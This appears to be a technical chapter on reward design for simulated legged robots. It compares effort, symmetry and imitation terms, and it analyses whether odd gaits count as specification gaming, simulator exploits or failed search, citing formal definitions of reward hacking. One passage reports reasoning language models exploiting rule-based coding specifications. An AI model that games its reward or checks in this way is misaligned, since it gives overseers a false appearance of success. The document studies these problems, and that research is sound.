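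$$r = -w_v\,|\bar v - \hat v| \;-\; E_{\text{tilt}} \;-\; w_l\,|c| \;+\; E_{\text{alive}} \;-\; w_e \lVert a \rVert .$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average forward speed over the last two seconds, $\hat v$ the requested speed, $c$ the sideways drift and $a$ the joint torques. $E_{\text{tilt}}$ penalizes a tilted torso or head, and $E_{\text{alive}}$ is a survival bonus.

Many locomotion rewards include an effort penalty like the last term. Yu and colleagues observe that designers usually keep its weight $w_e$ low for fear of disrupting the main task, so the penalty hardly limits the torques. When they raised the weight without giving the bodies any help, the bodies failed to move forward, to keep their balance, or both.

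Their remedy was a curriculum of physical assistance. Early in training, simulated forces hold the body up from the sides and push it forward. The algorithm adjusts these forces to the learner's skill and gradually removes them, until the body walks alone with the strong penalty still in place. The reward formula stays the same throughout, so the assistance helps the search reach a low-energy gait without changing which gait scores best.

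For symmetry, Yu and colleagues added a term to the training loss instead of the reward. If $\mu(s)$ is the policy's command in state $s$, and $M$ swaps left and right, the term penalizes

$$\lVert \mu(s) - M(\mu(M(s))) \rVert^2 .$$

The policy should respond to a mirrored situation with a mirrored command. This doesn't force both legs to move at once, because it compares the left leg's response in one pose with the right leg's response in the mirrored pose. Measuring symmetry directly would require a stretch of walking before any reward could be given, and the measurement would mean little while the body was still flailing.

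Without the symmetry term, learning took significantly more trials and produced lopsided gaits. With both additions, the method worked on the lower half of a two-legged body, a full humanoid, a quadruped and a hexapod. Yu and colleagues describe the results as much closer to the motion of a real person. Symmetry still allows many other motions, including a two-footed hop and a slide on the back with both legs kicking.

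#### Effort in muscle models

An effort term is much more effective for selecting between gaits when the task fixes the speed. Suppose two gaits both reach 1 metre per second, one using 24 joules per second and the other 35, as in Margolis and Agrawal's measurements. Both earn the same reward for speed, so any penalty on energy ranks the 24-joule gait first. If the reward instead increases with speed and the gait that uses more energy is half a metre per second faster, the penalty must outweigh the reward for that extra speed to rank the slower gait first.

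This may explain why the models in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, trained with a term for muscle effort, walked much like people but hopped at maximum speed.

In practice, a tiny penalty doesn't break a tie, because its effect must stand out from the variation between training runs. The effort penalty in the prosthetics competition was too weak to do so.

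### Recorded movement

A designer who can't describe a natural gait can show one. DeepMimic (Peng et al., 2018) plays a clip of recorded movement alongside the simulation and rewards the policy for matching the clip's pose and motion at each moment. The simulated body still obeys physics, so the policy has to find torques that reproduce the clip without making the body fall. This removes most of the freedom that a word like "walk" leaves, since each joint has a target throughout the movement.

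Matching a recorded clip moment by moment also makes the task narrower than a designer may want. A robot that has to climb a kerb can't exactly follow a clip of someone walking on a flat floor. Adversarial motion priors, which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2021, drop the moment-by-moment comparison. A second neural network learns to distinguish short stretches of the policy's movement from stretches of the recordings, and the policy earns reward when the network classifies its movement as recorded. A separate reward covers the task, such as reaching a target. The policy can then select which recorded movements to use and when.

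This leaves the task under-specified in a new way, because the policy can score well with the network by imitating only a small part of the recordings. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that when the collection is large and varied, the policy may imitate only a few movements and ignore others that would suit the task better.

Recordings also aren't available for every body. Yu and colleagues object that motion data can't be applied to arbitrary bodies, and no animal built like Ant exists to be filmed. A recording also shows how a body should move when undisturbed, but not how to recover from a shove. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained a Unitree G1 to follow recorded human movement, including a dance of more than two minutes that the real robot completed. They found its behaviour more stable when, during training, they also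 pushed the robot and varied the friction, masses and motor settings.

### What "walk forward" leaves unsaid

The same paper lists the reward terms a designer has to add when there is no recording to follow. Seo and colleagues trained the G1 and another commercial humanoid, the Booster T1, to walk at requested speeds. They report that rewards for humanoids often have more than 20 terms. They aimed for fewer than ten and added a term only when they found it necessary, so their list is closer to a minimum than most.

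| Reward term | What "walk forward" leaves open |
|---|---|
| Follow the requested speed and turning rate | how fast, and in which direction |
| Follow a target foot height | whether the feet lift or shuffle |
| Stay near a default pose | whether the joints bend to extremes |
| Keep the feet parallel and uncrossed | where the feet point, and whether the legs cross |
| Survival bonus | whether to stay up at all |
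| Keep the torso upright | whether to lean, crouch forward or twist |
| Limit changes in command | whether the joints jitter |

Only the first row concerns getting somewhere. The other rows describe how to move, and a person told to "walk forward" would not need them.

The reward is also only part of the specification, so a count of reward terms leaves out other features of the training that shape the gait. An episode ends if any part of the robot other than its feet touches the ground, which rules out gaits such as walking on the elbows. The algorithm adds a mirrored copy of its experience to encourage a symmetrical gait. The requested speed changes every ten seconds and is zero a fifth of the time, so that the robot learns to stand still instead of marching on the spot. During most of the training, the robot is pushed every five to ten seconds.

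The number of reward terms varies widely, though it's only a rough measure because it also depends on how a designer groups them. HalfCheetah's reward has two terms and Yu and colleagues' has five. Margolis and Agrawal used 18: two for the task, six for matching the selected gait, and ten for stable, smooth movement that would carry over to a real robot.

A reward with more terms is harder to tune because each term needs a weight. Three candidate weights per term give 6,561 combinations for eight terms and about 387 million for 18. Nobody tries them all, so the weights in a long reward are the values the designer had reached when they stopped adjusting.

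### One reward, two algorithms

Designers usually stop adjusting the reward when the gait looks right, but that gait comes from a particular learning algorithm. In *FastTD3*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained the G1 in simulation with two algorithms, PPO and FastTD3, a faster version of TD3. They used two rewards, one that earlier designers had tuned for PPO and one that they tuned for FastTD3 by strengthening the penalties.

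| Algorithm | Reward tuned for PPO | Reward tuned for FastTD3 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | natural walk | learns slowly, walks too slowly |
| FastTD3 | abrupt arm movements | smooth, stable walk |

Each reward produced a good gait with its own algorithm, but with the other algorithm it produced a gait that the researchers considered unfit for a real robot. They conclude that the return, the usual measure, may not capture whether a policy is useful in practice.

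The comparison is based on how the gaits looked, so it doesn't show whether the first reward was misspecified or under-specified. If the gait with abrupt arm movements scored higher than PPO's natural walk, the reward was misspecified, and PPO produced a good gait only because it failed to find a bad one that scored higher. If the two scored about the same, the reward was under-specified, and each algorithm was biased toward a different one of the tied gaits. Comparing the returns of both policies under that reward would show which was the case.

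Survival bonuses are another example. Mania and colleagues removed the default bonus during training because their random search produced bodies that stood still for 1,000 steps to collect it. But Reda and colleagues' walker fell forward without the bonus. Mania and colleagues, whose policies add no random noise to their commands, suspect that the bonus was there to help policies that do, since those can't stand perfectly still.

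A more complete specification may reduce this dependence on the algorithm. In the later humanoid paper, Seo and colleagues report that their short list of reward terms worked with PPO, FastTD3 and a third algorithm, on both robots. But they had also changed the action limits, the algorithm settings and much else, and they didn't test which changes made the reward less dependent on the algorithm.

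### The price of a narrower task

A restriction that rules out odd gaits can also rule out fast ones. When Margolis and Agrawal tested their quadruped on flat ground over a wide range of speeds and turning rates, the policy with no prescribed gait followed the commands best, scoring 0.94 for forward and sideways speed and 0.76 for turning. The trot scored 0.92 and 0.70, and the other three gaits scored between 0.83 and 0.88 for speed and between 0.63 and 0.66 for turning. The prescribed gaits lost the most when the robot had to run and turn fast at the same time, because a fixed pattern of footsteps makes this awkward.

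Penalties can also prevent a gait from appearing. Early in training the robot moves badly, so it is penalized for jerky, lopsided or wasteful movement before it receives much reward for walking. Yu and colleagues' assisting forces are one way to address this. Seo and colleagues instead start with weak penalties and strengthen them as the robot stays up longer, much as Zhu and colleagues did with Spot.

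Added reward terms can themselves be wrong. Margolis and Agrawal wanted to control how widely their robot placed its feet. The obvious reward, for keeping a constant distance between the left and right feet, would penalize good turning, because a robot that turns quickly has to move its feet sideways relative to each other. They instead used a formula that computes where each foot should land for the requested speed and turning rate. Writing that formula requires a fair amount of knowledge about walking, which learning from a simple reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

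Large penalties can also make an early fall the best option. Margolis and Agrawal avoid this by multiplying instead of adding:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} \times e^{\,0.02\, r_{\text{aux}}} .$$

The task reward $r_{\text{task}}$ is always positive, and $r_{\text{aux}}$ is the sum of all the penalties, which is zero or negative. Penalties that add up to −50 reduce the reward to 37% of its full value, and no penalty can push it below zero, so the robot never gains reward by falling. But the multiplication also makes the penalties scale with the task reward, so a robot that barely follows the requested speed gains very little by moving well.

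## Specification gaming, simulator bug or failed search

A designer who sees an unwanted gait can change the reward, repair the physics engine or improve the search. The right choice depends on what went wrong, and researchers have explained the same odd motions in different ways. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Whether a cheetah on its back or a robot sliding on hooked legs fits this definition depends on whether "specification" means the reward alone or includes the simulator, and whether "satisfies" means earning the highest possible return or just a good one.

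### The simulator as part of the specification

Krakovna and colleagues count the simulator as part of the task specification, so for them the hooked-leg slide is specification gaming. They call it a failure of abstraction, meaning that the designer relied on a simplified picture of the task that turned out to be false. The designer of a reward can make the same mistake. In another of their examples, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. The designers had assumed that a high bottom face meant a lifted block, much as the walker's designer assumed that two legs pressing on each other couldn't move the body. Probably nobody wrote down either assumption, and Krakovna and colleagues note that such details often never occur to the designer.

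The best argument for this reading is that the training signal does not show which transitions result from simulator bugs, so the learning algorithm works correctly whether or not it exploits those bugs.

But this interpretation also uses one name for nearly every fault outside the learning algorithm, so a designer who is told that a task is misspecified still doesn't know whether to check the reward code or the collision code.

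### Bugs as a separate class

Lehman and colleagues separate specification gaming from simulator bugs. They list Krcah's somersaulting poles and Sims's falling towers under "misspecified fitness functions", and the twitching swimmers and vibrating soft robots under "unintended debugging". In the second group, the scoring rule may be sound. A score for swimming speed favours good swimmers if the water is simulated accurately, whereas better physics would not have prevented Krcah's somersaulting poles.

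Specification gaming and simulator bugs also need different checks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists them separately in a table for diagnosing failed training. For reward hacking, a common synonym for specification gaming, it recommends looking for a loophole in the reward, and for a simulator bug, testing whether a scripted policy can reproduce the impossible behaviour.

Some cases fit neither class neatly. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scored by a physicists' model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model, but the next result broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a misspecified fitness function, but the same formula defined both the physics and the score, so it was just as much a simulator bug.

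Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to that collection, divide cases by whether the reward is flawed or the environment leaves too much open. They call the line between the two "necessarily fuzzy" and give an example from the game StarCraft II. Researchers were training policies to control small armies. The policies learned to move the armies out of the area where they had control, and the game's own, fairly competent, program then took over the fighting. The researchers changed the boundary rule, so Dharna and colleagues class the behaviour as exploiting the environment. They add that it would have counted as exploiting the reward if the researchers had penalized the handover instead.

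By that standard, the hooked-leg slide is a simulator bug if the designer fixes the collision code, but specification gaming if the designer subtracts points when the legs touch. Its classification then depends on the chosen fix as much as on the cause.

An unnatural gait can be attributed to a simulator bug without evidence of one. Dharna and colleagues recount how Batra and colleagues removed the height limit that normally ends a simulated humanoid's episode after a fall. The humanoid immediately dropped to the floor and pushed itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues later describe this as exploiting bugs in the physics engine, but they report no bug, and a body can move this way without one. The only known change was the removal of the height limit.

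### Odd gaits as failed search

Irpan takes "satisfies" in the stricter sense. To him, reward hacking implies a clever solution that earns more reward than the intended one, and he calls it the exception. In his experience, the more common failure is a poor local optimum like the inverted cheetah's.

This is plausible because a hack requires the search to find a solution that scores higher than the designer's, while a local optimum only requires the search to stop too early. A better search could help distinguish the two explanations. It should eventually replace the cheetah's back-slide with a run if the slide is a local optimum, but produce more back-slides if they outscore running.

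*Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that announced the public list of cases, calls the category "somewhat vague" but, like Irpan, limits it to clear hacks, "not just suboptimal solutions". The list doesn't follow this rule strictly, since it includes the hopping skeletons from the Learning to Run challenge even though the best entries in that contest ran.

Dharna and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about frequency, arguing that creativity and "even mischief" are the rule for AI agents. Their evidence is that a reinforcement learning algorithm found the hip-gliding humanoid and an evolutionary algorithm found the similar elbow-walking hexapod. However, both algorithms were designed to collect gaits with every possible amount of foot contact, including none, which is not a goal of an ordinary search for speed. The resemblance is good evidence that different algorithms can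 find the same trick, but not that most training runs end in one.

### When only the comparison matters

Krakovna and colleagues also point out that none of this matters when a researcher is comparing learning algorithms, which requires a difficult objective that is the same for all of them. An algorithm that finds a loophole has found a new way to achieve the objective, so specification gaming is a good sign for this purpose. The cartwheeling HalfCheetah would then be an impressive result, because its slower rivals had the same body, physics engine and reward.

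This is a fair defence of benchmarks, but it holds only if the score stays defined and means the same thing in every run. The fastest cartwheels crashed the simulator. A rare exploit can also decide a comparison by itself. Suppose algorithm A reaches a return of 10,000 in each of five runs, while algorithm B reaches 5,000 in four and cartwheels to 50,000 in the fifth. B has the higher mean, 14,000 to 10,000, but A's median is twice B's. B's higher mean is a poor reason to choose it for a new robot, because it comes from a single cartwheeling run.

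### Hacking as a conflict between two rewards

A formal definition needs some way to represent what the designer wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use two reward functions: a proxy, which the algorithm maximizes, and a true reward, which expresses the designer's wishes. Both apply to the same environment, with the same states, actions, transition rule, starting states and discount. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards, the pair is hackable when there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

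$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A task is hackable if a change of policy can improve the proxy while making the true result worse. In the invented example of a misspecified cheetah task, scrambling on the back returned 4,900 and running upright returned 4,700. The designer prefers running upright, so the task is hackable.

In the under-specified version, both motions had a return of 4,700. These two policies alone don't meet the definition, because the proxy reward scores them equally and the definition requires the two rewards to rank policies in opposite orders. Adding a slightly slower upright run, with a return of 4,690, is enough to meet it. The scramble has a higher proxy return than this run, but the designer would surely still choose the run.

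Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If policies may choose their actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, which excludes a walking body with continuous joint angles, but the cheetah example works the same way. By this standard, practically any reward that leaves out something the designer cares about is hackable. They call their definition arguably too strict and stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A search may never reach the policies that expose the conflict.

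#### A slide that needs a bug

The hooked-leg slide is harder to express in these terms. Suppose that the designer really wants only distance, in any style. The proxy and the true reward are then identical, so no policy is a hack. The fault lies in the transition rule. Let $\hat T$ be the faulty engine, $T$ correct physics and $R$ the reward for distance. If the slide goes further than a walk only because of the bug, then

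$$J_R^{\hat T}(\text{slide}) > J_R^{\hat T}(\text{walk}) \quad\text{but}\quad J_R^{T}(\text{slide}) < J_R^{T}(\text{walk}).$$

The definition allows for two rewards but only one transition rule, so it leaves this reversal out.

A learned simulator can cause the same problem. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy inside a neural network that predicted what would happen next in the video game Doom. Dharna and colleagues quote Ha and Schmidhuber's account of a policy that moved so that the simulated monsters never fired during some runs, and fireballs that had begun to form went out. The real game doesn't work like this, so the trick would have failed there under the same scoring rule.

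The definition can still cover simulator bugs if the true reward forbids exploiting them. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about reward tampering, in which an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward. A reward function could in principle prohibit tampering if the state records its effects. For a walker, the true reward could be zero whenever two legs overlap, because the engine can report the depth of the overlap. An integration error is harder to exclude, because the faulty part of the motion can't be identified from the positions and speeds in a single state.

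#### A threshold for hacking

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects Skalse and colleagues' condition as too restrictive and asks for a threshold of true reward below which a policy counts as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the resulting definition. The proxy must first be a reasonable one, which means that it correlates with the true reward for some reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is hackable if the best policy for the proxy, $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$, does worse than the reference policy on the true reward $r$:

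$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Whether a sliding walker counts as hacking depends on the reference policy. If the reference is a decent hand-made walk, replacing it with a worse slide counts as hacking. If the reference issues random commands and falls over, even an ugly slide may be an improvement. The definition covers only the best policy for the proxy, so a cheetah stuck on its back in a local optimum doesn't meet it with any reference.

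### A hidden performance function

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, turned a similar idea into small test environments in which an agent moves between the squares of a grid. The agent learns from a reward $R$, and the researchers judge it by a hidden performance function $R^*$. They call it a specification problem when the two functions differ, and a robustness problem when the functions are identical but the agent still has trouble.

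"AI Safety Gridworlds" includes a boat race among its specification problems. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the clockwise direction, while the performance function counts laps. Stepping back and forth on one arrow earns the same reward as sailing round the track, so the task is under-specified rather than misspecified. Both algorithms in the study learned to step back and forth. A HalfCheetah on its back would also be a specification problem if the performance function included staying upright.

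Leike and colleagues treat the gap between a simulator and the real world as a robustness problem, because the reward stays the same while the environment changes. By that reasoning, the slide that depends on a simulator bug is a robustness problem rather than a specification problem. Their example is a grid with a bridge across lava, and they shifted the bridge by one square after training. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, minus one per step, but the two trained agents averaged −72.5 and −78.5 on the shifted grid and sometimes ran straight at the lava.

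They also argue that specification problems deserve more attention, because robustness problems tend to correct themselves. An agent that becomes more robust usually earns more reward, but a faulty reward gives it no incentive to correct the fault. This correction doesn't happen for a walker trained entirely in a faulty simulator. The bug raises its reward there, so more training makes it more dependent on the bug, and only experience under correct physics would penalize the slide. In this respect a simulator exploit resembles a specification problem, which is a point in favour of Krakovna and colleagues' broad reading.

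### Two questions about each motion

Much of this disagreement is about terminology. Most of it can be avoided by asking whether the motion would work under correct physics and whether it outscores the intended motion in the simulator used for training. In the table, "yes" in the physics column means that ordinary mechanics can explain the motion, whether or not anyone has tested it. "Unknown" means that there isn't enough published evidence to answer the question.

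| Motion | Works under correct physics? | Outscores the intended motion? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krcah's somersaulting poles | yes | yes, nearly tenfold | misspecified task |
| Hiders that run away endlessly | yes | yes | misspecified task |
| Sims's falling towers | yes | unknown | misspecified task or failed search |
| Crab-like walk with a prosthesis | yes | about equal | under-specified task |
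| Jittery Hopper and Walker2D | yes | about equal | under-specified task |
| Hopping in the Learning to Run challenge | yes | no | failed search |
| Walker2D standing still for its bonus | yes | no | failed search |
| Spinning Reacher arm | yes | no | failed search |
| HalfCheetah on its back | unknown | probably not | probably failed search |
| Cartwheeling HalfCheetah | unknown | yes | misspecified task, perhaps also a simulator exploit |
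| Humanoid gliding on its hips | unknown | unknown | undecided |
| Sims's twitching swimmers | no | probably | simulator exploit |
| Feldt's aircraft brakes | no | probably | simulator exploit |
| Vibrating soft robots | no | unknown | simulator exploit |
| Robot sliding on hooked legs | probably not | unknown | probably a simulator exploit |

The entry for the hiders is based on a report by Dharna and colleagues that hiders won every time with this strategy until the researchers enclosed the play area. The elbow-walking hexapod is not in the table because its researchers were searching for a gait without foot contact and had no particular motion in mind. Lehman and colleagues class the gait as unexpected but valid.

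Six of the 15 rows contain an unknown, and for four of those nobody published a return for the intended motion. That return matters even when the bug is obvious. If a proper walk would have scored more than the hooked-leg slide in the same faulty engine, the slide resulted from a failed search that happened to use a bug, and a better search could have removed it without fixing the bug.

A designer can often fill this gap by producing the intended motion another way, such as from recorded movement, and scoring it with the same reward. If the intended motion scores higher than the odd gait, the search failed. If it scores lower, the test is inconclusive, because a better version of the intended motion might still win.

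### Whether simulator bugs matter outside simulators

An obvious objection to taking these cases seriously is that the real world has no simulator bugs. For a walking robot, this is largely right. A real floor won't launch a foot into the air, so a policy that depends on such a launch will fail in its first real-world trial, though the failure may waste a training run or damage the robot.

Krakovna and colleagues reply that the underlying problem is the designer's false assumption, not the bug, and that designers make false assumptions about real systems too. In their example, the designers of a traffic management program assume that the routing software has no bugs or security holes, but a sufficiently clever agent might find one.

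The traffic program is hypothetical, but something similar has happened in a real search that used no simulator. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which Bird and Layzell evolved electronic circuits directly on a circuit board. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythmic signal, and they scored each circuit's output over samples of two milliseconds. One circuit with a near-perfect score was actually a radio receiver that used the tracks on the board as an antenna and amplified signals from nearby computers. The circuit obeyed the laws of physics, but it relied on a feature of the laboratory that the researchers had not considered part of the task.

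Software has more opportunities for such exploits, because the deployed environment can itself contain bugs. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that language models trained to reason at length have increasingly exploited rule-based specifications, most commonly in coding tasks.

This evidence supports the general claim that a search can exploit whatever its designer overlooked, but it doesn't show that a walking robot is more likely to find something to exploit in a real floor. A policy that stops learning after deployment also can't search for new exploits, so the objection mostly holds for a robot running one.

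### What the catalogues leave out

Most of the cases in the table come from collections of anecdotes, which can't show how often these things happen because they don't give the total number of training runs. Lehman and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues present 26, of which 16 are new first-hand accounts. The public list combined earlier lists with entries that readers sent in through a form, and had around 60 examples in 2020.

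When researchers select failures for surprise, the catalogue can contain more exploits than dull failures even if exploits are much rarer in training. Suppose that in 1,000 training runs, one finds a simulator exploit and 200 get stuck in dull local optima. If researchers report every exploit but only one in 500 dull failures, they submit an average of 0.4 dull failures per exploit. Exploits then make up about 71% of the catalogue, although dull failures were 200 times as common.

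Researchers also leave many exploits unreported. Lehman and colleagues say that people usually treat them as obstacles, fix the bug and carry on, so most of the stories spread only by word of mouth. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than the catalogues suggest. Several catalogues are also not independent evidence, because they share cases. For example, Sims's towers appear in both Lehman and colleagues' collection and its sequel.

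Irpan's claim that local optima are much more common has the same weakness. He bases it on his experience and on what other researchers told him, and he admits that some of his stories are second-hand.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) makes a related complaint, that researchers have "largely catalogued observationally" what they happened to find after training or deployment. It uses a cleaning task with a deliberate gap between the proxy and the true reward, so that researchers can measure exactly how much a countermeasure helps. This doesn't show how often such gaps arise by accident. Neither does an experiment by Pan and colleagues, which Skalse and colleagues cite. Pan and colleagues found reward hacking in five of nine settings, but they wrote the proxy rewards for all nine in order to study hacking.

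To estimate a rate, researchers would have to fix the tasks and the number of runs in advance, then inspect and classify every gait, including the unremarkable ones. A sample of one hundred, like Mania and colleagues' humanoids, would be a good size. Even if none of the hundred used a simulator error, the true rate for that body, reward and algorithm could still be about 3%.
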